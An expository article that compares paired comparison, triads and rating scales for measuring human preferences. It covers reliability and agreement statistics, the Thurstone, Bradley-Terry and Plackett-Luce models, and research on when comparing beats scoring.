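# Paired comparisons, triads and rating scales: how reliably they measure human preferences

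## Pairs, triads and ratings, and what reliability means

Paired comparison, triads and rating scales are three ways to find out which items in a set people prefer, or which have the most of some quality such as clarity or sweetness. In a paired comparison, a judge sees two items and says which is better. In a triad, the judge sees three items and ranks them or picks the best. With a rating scale, the judge gives each item a number or a labelled level, usually one item at a time. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a statistical model for paired comparison in 1927, and Rensis Likert published his agree-disagree questions in 1932. Market researchers, examiners and survey designers all use these methods. AI developers now also use them to collect the human judgements that train a reward model, which scores another AI model's outputs to guide that model's training. Errors in the judgements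 can therefore affect the final system.

### One task in three formats

Suppose four pupils answer the exam question "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and a school wants to know whose answer is best. Call the answers A, B, C and D. The table shows what a judge would read in each format and what one judge's data might look like.

| Format | What the judge reads | Questions needed to cover everything | One judge's data |
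|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | "Which answer is better, A or B?" | 6 | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D |
| Triad | "Rank answers A, B and C from best to worst." | 4 | A-B-C, A-B-D, A-C-D, B-C-D |
| Rating scale | "How good is answer A, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good)?" | 4 | A 5, B 4, C 4, D 2 |

The workload grows at very different speeds. A set of *k* items contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 answers make 4,950 pairs and as many as 161,700 triads, but only 100 ratings per judge. Researchers who use pairs or triads on large sets therefore show each judge a selection. The four triads in the table contain twelve pairwise orders, which means that every pair turns up twice. If the judge only picks the best of each three, the same triads yield A, A, A and B, and nobody learns how C compares with D. (The word "triad" also names a similarity test in which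 people pick the odd one out of three. That is a different task and not the one meant here.)

The ratings also seem to show distance, since D trails C by two points and B trails A by one. But treating a two-point gap as twice a one-point gap is an assumption. Sageder, Demleitner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Applying Voting Methods in User Research* that single items of this kind usually hold only ordinal information (which is better), not cardinal information (by how much). One judge's paired choices contain no distances, so researchers estimate them by pooling many choices and fitting a model such as Thurstone's or the later Bradley-Terry model.

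Ratings also reflect how each judge uses the scale. On a scale from 1 to 9, one person scores the word "good" as 7 and another as 8, though they may feel the same about it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list this among the format's weaknesses, along with judges' tendency to drift towards a favourite region of the scale and the difficulty of choosing how many points to offer. With too few points, judges cannot place an item between two levels, and with too many, they answer less consistently. They also note that a rating is never quite a judgement of one item alone, since nobody can sensibly score "good" below "okay". Judges still compare items mentally, but those comparisons are not recorded.

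### Ties, strength of preference, and best-worst scaling

A judge who thinks B and C equally good can give them the same score on a rating scale. In a paired comparison, the judge can express this only if the designer offers a third answer, such as "about the same". Forcing a choice is reasonable when the items clearly differ but risky when they do not. De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013) explain the risk in *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*. A person who likes three brands equally may choose B over A, then C over B, then A over C, because chance settles each choice. These answers form a circular preference, although the person's real opinion is consistent.

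Their own experiment used graded comparison, which records the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Students at a Dutch university divided a fixed number of points between two brands of bottled water. The total was five, seven, nine or eleven, depending on the group. With seven points, a judge of the Moon answers might give six to A and one to B, or four to A and three to B if A is barely better. An odd total rules out an even split, so the choice is still forced. Other designs use labels such as "much better" and "slightly better" instead of points.

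In best-worst scaling, the judge sees a small set of items, typically four, and picks the best and the worst. The whole Moon task takes one question, in which the judge picks A as best and D as worst. These picks settle five of the six pairs and leave only B against C open. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the format to score 3,207 English words and phrases by how positive they are, and each term appeared in eight different sets of four. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

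### Four things called reliability

"Reliability" can mean at least four properties of preference data, and a format may do well on one and badly on another. In *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison*, for example, Brown and Peterson (2009) used data from five studies and separately measured internal reliability, the consistency of choices, and test-retest reliability.

Internal consistency means that a judge does not contradict himself within one sitting, as he would by preferring B to C, C to D and D to B, which is a cycle. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, note that the paired format reveals such inconsistent choices. Ratings cannot reveal them, because any list of numbers can be put in order, so the absence of cycles in ratings is no evidence that the judge was careful. A single triad ranking cannot contain a cycle either,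 but two overlapping triads can conflict if the judge ranks A above B in one and below it in the other. Repeating a question can test consistency in every format. De Beuckelaer and colleagues, for example, showed each student ten pairs and then the first pair again.

Test-retest reliability is how closely a judge's answers on a second occasion match their first. If the interval is too short, the judge remembers the first answers, and if it is too long, the preference itself may have changed. De Beuckelaer and colleagues therefore left at least two weeks between their two rounds. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on patient questionnaires also treats the interval as a key consideration, according to Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had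 workers rate 180 terms twice on a nine-point scale, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average, and changes became more common as the interval grew. They give no matching figure for best-worst scaling, so this result doesn't show that another format does better than ratings.

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different judges give the same answers about the same items. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians each classify the same 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Any two of them agree on 73% of the traces on average. One of the five says "abnormal" nearly twice as often as the others, and without that doctor the average rises to 88%. Low agreement can therefore come from one judge's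 habits. When people judge which answer they like, unlike when they classify heart traces, disagreement may be a finding rather than an error, because two people with different preferences may both be right about themselves.

The fourth property is whether a fresh sample of judges would produce the same final ranking. The usual test is split-half reliability. Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly divided the answers for each term into two halves, scored every term separately from each half, correlated the two rankings, and averaged the result over 100 such splits. For ratings, with ten per term in each half, the correlation was 0.95, even though 37% of these same ratings changed on repetition. Averaging ten people's answers smooths out much of each person's inconsistency. Inconsistent judges are therefore acceptable when the goal is to rank items, but not when it is to learn what a particular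 judge thinks. Split-half reliability can also be lower. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a project on how closely sentences relate in meaning in African and Asian languages, reports values from 0.64 to 0.96 across its datasets, all of them collected with best-worst scaling.

### Validity

None of these four properties guarantees validity, which is how far the judgments track what they are meant to measure. Suppose answer A, which comes first in the table, contains the common mistake that the Moon does not spin. In fact, it spins once per orbit, which is why the same side always faces the Earth. If every judge shares the mistake, they will all put A first, without any cycles, and will do so again next month. A new panel with the same belief would return the same ranking. All four kinds of reliability would then be perfect, but the ranking would be wrong as a measure of accuracy. The same data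 would be valid as a measure of which answer people find convincing, so a claim about validity has to specify what is being measured.

To test validity, researchers need an independent measure to compare people's answers with. Sageder and colleagues timed 24 people as they hit targets with a computer mouse at four tracking speeds. Each person then rated every speed on a five-point scale, by agreeing or disagreeing that they had hit the target quickly with it, and ranked the four speeds by arranging paper strips, with no ties allowed. The ratings and rankings picked the same best and worst speeds as the measured times did. The correct order of the middle two was debatable, because it depended on whether the researchers averaged the times across people or first turned each person's times into a ranking. Only the second method matched the participants' opinions. Sageder and colleagues call their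 results preliminary weak evidence, which seems fair for four options and no replication.

### The agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. With more than two judges, researchers usually average it over all pairs of judges.

Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

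$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Versions of kappa differ in how they define chance. If chance means tossing a fair coin between two answers, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa equals $2p_o - 1$, which turns 70% agreement into 0.40. Add a "tie" button that judges use as often as the other two answers, and chance agreement drops to a third; the same 70% now gives 0.55. Kappa can also collapse when nearly all the answers are alike. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, and one item combined 97% agreement with a kappa of 0.027. Paired comparisons mostly escape this problem if the designer randomises which item appears on the left, since judges then choose "left" about half the time.

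The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest (here, real differences between items) divided by the total variance, which also includes error. The absolute agreement version is lower when one judge consistently scores higher than another, while the consistency version ignores such a constant offset. Both versions depend on the items as well as the judges. Four answers of nearly equal quality will produce a low ICC even if the judges are as careful as usual, because the real differences are small relative to the error.

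Kendall's W measures how similarly a group of judges rank the same items, from 0 (no common trend) to 1 (unanimity). It tends to be higher for small groups. For example, two judges whose rankings are uncorrelated have a W of 0.5.

### Why the figures do not line up

These statistics can differ widely for the same ratings. For example, one teacher rates the Moon answers 5, 4, 4 and 2, and a stricter colleague rates them 4, 3, 3 and 1. Their raw agreement is 0%, since they give no answer the same score. The ICC is 0.76 for absolute agreement and 1 for consistency, and Kendall's W is also 1 after the standard correction for ties. If the teachers had instead made paired choices in line with their ratings, they would have agreed on every pair in which they had a preference.

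For the same reason, 70% agreement on a two-way choice and a correlation of 0.70 between ratings are different quantities, although they look alike. Coin-tossing judges would score 50% on the first and 0 on the second. A conversion exists for an idealised case. If two judges' ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and each judge chooses between randomly drawn items in line with those ratings, the chance that they choose the same item is

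$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.70 then corresponds to about 75% agreement, and 70% agreement to a correlation of about 0.59. Real data often break these assumptions because rating scales have few levels and many ties, and researchers often choose which pairs to show. Agreement falls towards 50% when the items in a pair are closely matched, even if the judges are just as good. Many published correlations, including the 0.95 above, also compare averages over several people, whereas percentage agreement usually compares one person with another.

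A fair test of best-worst scaling against rating scales must give both the same items and score them with the same statistic. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this using split-half reliability, and also kept the total number of annotations equal. But one best-worst annotation covers four terms and requires two choices, while one rating covers a single term, and they did not study the difference in mental effort.

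## Statistical theory of pairs and ratings

If 75% of judges choose Moon answer A over answer B and 95% choose A over D, that is some reason to think D lies further below A than B does. The standard models of paired comparison turn such percentages into distances, so they work only if judges sometimes disagree with each other or with themselves.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

A person's impression of an item varies from one look to the next. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) models each impression as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the item's latent value, which is its unobserved worth to the judge. The judge picks the item with the higher draw. Two items with the same latent value each win half the time, and an item with a much higher latent value than the other wins nearly always.

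For items A and B, the law is

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the latent values, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads of the two distributions, and $r$ is the correlation between the two draws. The term $x_{AB}$ converts the share of choices that went to A into standard deviations, using a table of the normal distribution. A share of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 95% becomes 1.64. The correlation can have either sign. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both of two handwriting samples, which makes *r* positive, but a very fine sample can also make its neighbour look worse, which makes *r* negative.

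The full law has too many unknowns for everyday use. Even if *r* is the same for every pair, researchers need at least five items before they have enough equations to solve for everything. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that the draws are uncorrelated and that every item has the same spread. With that spread as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

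$$S_A - S_B = 1.414\,x_{AB}$$

He thought this good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to prove more useful.

The law originally described one person who compares the same pair many times. Most studies instead have many people compare it once each. Thurstone acknowledged that this requires an extra assumption, that the impressions of the whole group follow a normal distribution, which he considered safe unless prejudices for or against some feature split the group. Distances estimated from a group reflect how widely people share a preference, and only indirectly how strongly anyone holds it. If all 100 members of a panel find A very slightly better than B and choose it, the model places the two items infinitely far apart. If 60 members love A and 40 mildly prefer B, the model places them close together.

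### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a formula in 1952 that is easier to calculate with, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. If *a* and *b* are the latent values of A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The difference *a* − *b* equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge chooses A. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units, and AI developers use it to train reward models.

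Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each pair has odds of 3 to 1, which give a distance of ln 3, or 1.10. The distance from A to C is therefore 2.20, or odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Under Thurstone's Case V, 75% corresponds to a distance of 0.674 standard deviations. The distance from A to C is then 1.349 standard deviations, which corresponds to A beating C 91% of the time.

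The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V make such similar predictions that they are hard to tell apart with data. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Case V predicts 91%. Even if a researcher knew both 75% figures exactly, they would need nearly 3,000 choices between A and C for that gap to reach two standard errors. In relative terms, the models differ more at the extremes. If both 75% figures were 90% instead, Bradley-Terry would give C a 1.2% chance against A, while Case V would give it 0.5%.

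The assumption behind both models, that one number per item explains every pair, can be false. If A beat C only 75% of the time in the example above, no set of latent values would fit all three results. Neither model can reproduce a population in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Researchers usually estimate the latent values by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed choices most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the values at which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An item that wins every comparison has no finite estimate, because a higher value always fits better. Lopsided results are also poor evidence about distance. With 100 judges, changing one vote moves the estimated distance from 0 to 0.04 when a 50-50 split becomes 51-49, but from 3.89 to 4.60 when 98-2 becomes 99-1. Thurstone recommended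 giving lopsided results less weight for this reason.

### What paired choices do not recover

Adding 10 to every latent value leaves the differences between items unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers often make the values add up to zero. A school would collect the same choices whether its four Moon answers were all excellent or all terrible, so it could not use those choices to set a pass mark. It could add a fifth answer that examiners have already agreed is just good enough to pass, and see which of the others beat it.

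The unit is not fixed either, because it depends on how noisy the judges are. Suppose attentive judges choose A over B 90% of the time, a Bradley-Terry distance of 2.20. If a second panel has the same preferences but tosses a coin on one question in five, A's share falls to 82% and the distance to 1.52, although A and B have not changed. Researchers should therefore be careful when comparing distances from different panels.

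The model also requires that a chain of comparisons link any two items placed on the same scale. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, the data contain no information about whether A is better than C, however many judges there are. In one experiment in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had people judge ages from photographs. The pairs did not link all the photographs, so the researchers had to leave this experiment out when they estimated values from pooled answers.

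### Ratings and personal thresholds

Brown and Daniel (1990), in *Scaling of Ratings*, reviewed methods for analysing ratings for the US Forest Service, where a common task was to score the beauty of forest scenes. They describe rating as a two-step process. A judge first forms an impression of the scene and then checks it against a personal set of thresholds, such as how beautiful a scene has to be to deserve a 7. In symbols, judge *j* gives item *i* the score *m* if

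$$t_{j,m-1} < v_i + e_{ij} \le t_{j,m}$$

where $v_i$ is the latent value, $e_{ij}$ is the random error of that look, and the *t*'s are the judge's thresholds. Paired comparison avoids the thresholds, since the judge only has to decide which of two impressions is higher.

Brown and Daniel illustrate this with imaginary observers who have identical impressions of the same three scenes. One rates them 4, 7 and 10. Another has higher standards and rates them 2, 5 and 8. A third rates them 2, 4 and 6, because each point on this person's scale covers a wider range of beauty. Adding 2 to the second set of ratings gives the first, and so does multiplying the third set by 1.5 and adding 1. But a fourth observer's thresholds are further apart towards the ends of the scale, so no conversion of this kind works.

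Thresholds can also become uneven during a session. A judge who has given a poor scene the lowest score may later see a far worse one and have no lower score to give it. Brown and Daniel suggest first showing judges a preview of the full range of scenes. They cite a 1984 study that did this, in which ratings had a linear relationship with paired-comparison values, even at the extremes.

Uneven thresholds matter less when many people rate the same items. According to Brown and Daniel, averages over about 15 to 30 judges are robust in computer simulations, and in their own work more elaborate methods rarely changed the conclusions. They also warn that a single rating has no absolute meaning, because "strongly agree" in one setting may not equal "strongly agree" in another. So ratings have no true zero point either, although they do record whether a judge thought the whole set good or bad by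 his own standards.

### How harsh and lenient judges reverse a ranking

Personal thresholds distort ratings most when different judges rate different items, as often happens with exam scripts. Suppose two teachers agree that answer A deserves 8 and answer B deserves 7, but one marks two points too low and the other two points too high. If the harsh teacher marks A and the lenient one marks B, A scores 6 and B scores 9, even though both teachers think A is better.

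The usual correction is to subtract each judge's average from that judge's marks. The table shows this for two ways of dividing the answers. The harsh teacher marks A, D and E in the mixed split, and marks A, B and C in the sorted split.

| Answer | Fair mark | Mixed split: mark given | Minus judge's average | Sorted split: mark given | Minus judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | +2.3 | 6 | +1 |
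| B | 7 | 9 | +1.7 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 8 | +0.7 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | −0.7 | 7 | +1 |
| E | 4 | 2 | −1.7 | 6 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 5 | −2.3 | 5 | −1 |

In the mixed split, the raw marks put A third and rank F, the worst answer, above D and E. Subtracting the averages restores the correct order. In the sorted split, the same correction wrongly leaves A level with D and C level with F, because the harsh teacher's answers were better and the correction removed that difference along with the harshness. Dividing the answers at random makes this error less likely, but it can still happen by chance when each judge marks only a few answers.

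Brown and Daniel solve this by having all judges rate some of the same items, which they call a baseline. If the harsh teacher in the sorted split also marks D, the two marks for D are 3 and 7. Subtracting each teacher's own mark for D then gives +3, +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, which matches the fair marks exactly. Real marks contain random error, so one shared answer would not be enough. The baseline should represent the whole set, but a larger baseline leaves each judge time for fewer new items.

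Many researchers also divide by the standard deviation of each judge's marks, which produces z-scores. This corrects for judges who use a wide or narrow part of the scale. In one of Brown and Daniel's examples, one group's ratings of five scenes rise in steps of one point and another's in steps of two, yet both groups get identical z-scores. That is right if the groups differ only in how they use the scale, but it hides a real difference if the second group sees bigger differences between the scenes. Brown and Daniel say that it's impossible to tell from the ratings which is true. They assume that impressions are fairly stable and that thresholds vary, and call this a theoretical position. Standardising also sets every judge's average to zero, so the ratings, like paired choices, no longer show whether the set was good or bad overall.

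Some methods also weight judges by how well they agree with the rest. In Phillips's *A simulation study comparing the reliability and validity of methods of scoring*, standardising ratings and weighting judges by their estimated reliability tracked the true scores better than a simple consensus did. But Phillips generated the data from a model with a single underlying factor, so disagreement could only be error, whereas disagreement in real preferences need not be. Brown and Daniel show that when an observer gives the group's favourite item the lowest score of 1, one such method reverses the observer's order and puts that item first. This is sensible if the observer misread which end of the scale was good, but otherwise it records the opposite of what the observer preferred.

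Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, instead estimate each judge's severity as a separate term, alongside task difficulty. A model like this can handle the sorted split only if a chain of shared items, or other shared information, connects the judges, just as a chain of pairs has to connect the items in paired comparison.

### Why a fraction of the pairs is enough

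Estimating the latent values of *k* items does not require comparing every pair, which would take a great many judgments in a large set. Each comparison also gives indirect information about other pairs. If A often beats B and B often beats C, the model can place A above C without anyone having compared them.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that with a good choice of pairs, the average squared error per item is proportional to *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of items and *n* is the total number of comparisons. Doubling the number of items from 100 to 200 therefore doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy, although the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. The error for ratings is also proportional to *k*/*n*, but with a different constant.

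The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on which pairs judges compare. Suppose 100 answers are arranged in a row and judges compare each one only with its neighbours. To place the first answer relative to the last, the researcher must add up 99 estimated distances, each with its own error. If judges instead compare every answer with one common answer, any two answers are at most two steps apart. Shah and colleagues found that this star-shaped design achieves the best possible rate, as does comparing all pairs. In the row design, the error per item is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items, *k*. The same is true of two large groups of items joined by a single pair, even if judges make every comparison within each group.

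For small budgets they prefer a third design, an expander graph, in which each item is compared with only a few others but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. It also reaches the best rate, and it avoids a practical risk of the star design, which works badly if the common item is so good or so bad that nearly every comparison has the same result. They tested the theory with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers judged the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. Comparisons spread over all pairs gave the lowest errors, and the row design gave the highest.

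### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) works out when *n* paired comparisons give more accurate values than *n* ratings. A rating can take many values and a comparison only two, and ratings can be converted to comparisons by checking which number is higher, which cannot add information. This favours ratings if people compare by scoring both items in their heads, with the same errors, but not necessarily if comparing is a different and less noisy mental process.

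Their model of ratings is simple. Each rating equals the latent value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ for the noise in the difference between the two items. All latent values lie between −*B* and *B*, and the researcher knows *B* and $\sigma_o$. The judgements are numerous and spread evenly over the items or pairs. The average squared error per item, for the best method of estimation in the worst case, is then

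$$\text{ratings: } \frac{k\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{pairs: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{k\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{k\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparing is certain to win if $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scoring is certain to win if $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Since *k* and *n* cancel out, the choice of format depends only on the noise and the range of the items, and not on how many items or judgements there are.

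The two conditions leave a very wide range of cases undecided. If *B* and $\sigma_o$ are both 1, the theorem guarantees that comparing beats scoring if $\sigma_c$ exceeds about 100, and that scoring beats comparing if $\sigma_c$ is below about 0.004. Any realistic case lies in between. The 2015 paper restates the condition in more general terms but also leaves the exact boundary to future work.

When the items are close together and *n* is large, standard statistical theory puts the error for pairs at about $(\pi/4)\,k\sigma_o^2/n$, so comparing is more accurate than rating if $\sigma_o$ is less than 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. In Case V, the noise in a comparison comes from two looks, one at each item, so the noise per look has to be at least 20% lower than the noise in a rating. If a look is exactly as noisy as a rating, researchers need 57% more comparisons than ratings for the same accuracy.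 When items are far apart, comparisons have to be even less noisy to be more accurate than ratings, because judges nearly always choose the same item, which gives little information about the distance between the two.

Shah and colleagues tested whether comparisons are in fact less noisy than scores. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each worker to comparing or scoring. They turned each worker's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted ties as half an error. The table gives the figures from their 2015 paper.

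| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines* | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of images to a search* | 31% | 35% |

*These tasks have no correct answer, so the figure is how often workers disagreed with each other.

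Comparing did better than scoring in six of the seven tasks, though often only slightly. Workers also compared faster than they scored in every task. In the age task, the median time was 31 seconds for comparing and 70 for scoring. Differences in how harshly people score cannot explain the errors, because both scores in each converted pair came from the same person. This suggests that people compare better than they score even without such differences. The evidence is weakest for tasks with no right answer. On taglines, the 2014 paper reported 29% disagreement for comparing and 31% for scoring, so the two versions of the paper differ on which format did better.

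Shah and colleagues also estimated values from the pooled answers of five workers at a time, for the three tasks where this was possible. Pairs had about half the squared error of ratings for city distances (0.17 against 0.33), a somewhat smaller error for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), and almost the same error for spelling mistakes. Pairs also produced a more accurate order in all three tasks. But the result for city distances looks doubtful. The order from pooled ratings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.085 with the true order, so about 46% of pairs of distances were in the wrong order. Individual workers got only 20% wrong according to the table, and pooling should reduce errors. The 2014 paper reported an individual error rate of 46%, while the 2015 paper reported 20% with the same pooled results.

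The model of ratings above treats scale use as random noise, but scores can carry useful information beyond their order even when judges' scales differ in unknown ways. Wang and Shah (2018) proved this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, contrary to what many researchers think. Their methods assume only that each judge gives better items higher scores, yet they beat every method that uses the order alone. The two teachers from the earlier example show how this is possible. Suppose a coin toss decides which teacher marks A, the better answer, and which marks B. If the lenient teacher gets A, the marks are 10 for A and 5 for B, so A leads by five points. If the harsh teacher gets A, the marks are 6 for A and 9 for B, so B leads by three. Each teacher has marked only one answer, so a method based on order can only guess. But the lead is larger when the better answer is ahead, so someone who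 is more likely to pick the higher-marked answer when its lead is larger will be right more than half the time. The advantage over guessing may be tiny, since nothing limits how different the two scales are.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) studies how many human judgements an algorithm needs before it can reliably pick the best action. It proves that comparisons need no fewer samples than ratings if both have similar bias and noise. Theories that favour comparisons often assume that only ratings are biased. The paper argues that comparisons probably are less biased in practice, but it infers this from how well the standard model works rather than measuring it.

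Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in each format before choosing one, by collecting a few judgements on items whose true values are known. This is practical for circles and piano notes, but not for taglines or anything else where the goal is to find out what people like, because there are no true values.

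## Statistical theory of ranking three items

A judge who ranks three answers about the Moon A-B-C has put A above B, A above C and B above C. One triad therefore gives three pair results for one question. If the judge only picks the best of the three, the triad gives two.

There are six ways to rank three items. Three separate pair questions have two possible answers each, so they allow eight patterns. The two extra patterns are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Someone who answers pair questions by tossing a coin produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, on average. The same person ranking triads at random never does, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. So, as with ratings, the absence of cycles within triads is not evidence of consistency.

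### The Plackett-Luce model

The usual model for rankings, named after Robin Plackett and R. Duncan Luce, extends the Bradley-Terry model. The judge picks the best of the three items and then the better of the remaining two. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the latent values, then

$$P(\text{A-B-C}) = \frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b+e^c}\times\frac{e^b}{e^b+e^c}$$

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives an equivalent description in Thurstone's style. The judge draws a random value for each item and sorts the items by these values, which come from Gumbel distributions instead of normal ones.

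The table uses the earlier example, in which A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. It compares rankings under Plackett-Luce with three separate pair questions under Bradley-Terry, using the same latent values for both.

| Result | One ranking | Three separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 51.9% | 50.6% |
| A-C-B | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| B-A-C | 20.8% | 16.9% |
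| B-C-A | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| C-A-B | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| C-B-A | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Either cycle | impossible | 11.3% |

The pair percentages are the same in both columns, but C, the worst answer, beats both others in 7.7% of rankings and only 2.5% of sets of separate pairs. In a ranking, one lucky draw helps C against both A and B, whereas in separate pairs C needs two lucky draws.

Researchers should therefore not count the three pairs implied by a ranking of three items as independent evidence. Under standard statistical theory, when the items are closely matched, one Plackett-Luce ranking of three carries as much information as 2⅓ separate paired comparisons, and a best-of-three pick as much as 1⅓. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all three implied pairs as if they were separate answers still estimates the latent values nearly as accurately as the full ranking model does, but it makes the standard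 errors about 13% too small.

Researchers often split rankings into pairs, because many ranking models other than Plackett-Luce have no simple formula for the probability of a whole ranking. Zhao and Xia worked out which splits lead to the right values as the data grow. With normal draws, all the pairs should count equally. With Plackett-Luce, the pairs that match the first-place item with each item below it must have equal weight. The same goes for the second-place item, though its weight may differ from that of the first. Using only neighbours in the ranking breaks this rule. In the example above, A beats C in 90% of all rankings, but in only 82.5% of those in which the two are next to each other, so using only neighbours would place A and C too close together.

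### Balanced designs

With seven answers, A to G, there are 21 pairs. Seven triads cover all of them, and each pair meets exactly once:

A-B-C, A-D-E, A-F-G, B-D-F, B-E-G, C-D-G, C-E-F

Comparing every pair of 15 items once takes 105 paired comparisons or 35 triads. In general, covering each pair of *k* items exactly once takes *k*(*k* − 1)/6 triads. The mathematician Thomas Kirkman proved in 1847 that this is possible only when *k* leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6. It is therefore impossible for the four Moon answers, whose four triads cover every pair twice.

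With seven triads instead of 21 pairs, the judge answers a third as many questions and reads half as many texts (21 instead of 42). But seven triads give less information than 21 separate pairs. For closely matched items, one triad is worth 2⅓ pairs, so it takes nine triads to match 21 pairs and 45 to match 105. Triads still save effort if ranking three items takes less than 2⅓ times the effort of comparing two, and if people do it equally well. The number of triads needed to cover every pair still grows with the square of the number of items, so large sets require a selection of triads, just as they do with pairs.

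A balanced design can reveal some contradictions between triads, even though the ranking of a single triad cannot contain one. A judge may put A above B in the first triad, B above D in the fourth and D above A in the second, which is a cycle. Seven items form 35 possible sets of three. The judge ranks seven of these sets directly, and cycles can appear in the other 28. A judge who ranks at random will produce seven cycles on average, compared with 8.75 when judging the 21 pairs separately, so the number of cycles can still be used to test how carefully a judge ranked the items.

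### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It fails when some items are close substitutes, a problem the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In the standard example, half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and the red buses belong to two companies that passengers like equally. Every pair of buses ties, so Plackett-Luce gives each a third of the choices when all three are on offer. Two thirds of passengers would then take a red bus, although only half prefer red.

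Exam answers that tie in every pair can also differ in how often each is best. Suppose answers A, B and C all tie 50-50 in pairs. If readers' tastes for the three are independent, each answer is best for a third of readers. But if A and B are short and almost identical in wording, while C is long, readers who like short answers split evenly between A and B, and everyone else picks C. C is then best for half of the readers, and A and B for a quarter each.

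Between these extremes, C's share measures how closely tastes for A and B go together. If the latent values vary across readers in a normal distribution with equal means and spreads, with correlation *r* between A and B and none with C, then

$$P(\text{C is best}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1+r}{2}\right)$$

This gives 33% for a correlation of 0, 38% for 0.5, 43% for 0.8 and 50% for 1. The pair percentages are 50% throughout.

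### What pairs leave out and triads recover

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They assume that latent values follow a normal distribution across the population, with any means and correlations. For three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations then produce exactly the same pair percentages, so more paired comparisons do not help. Pairs still show which of two items most people prefer, but not how far apart the means are or which tastes go together.

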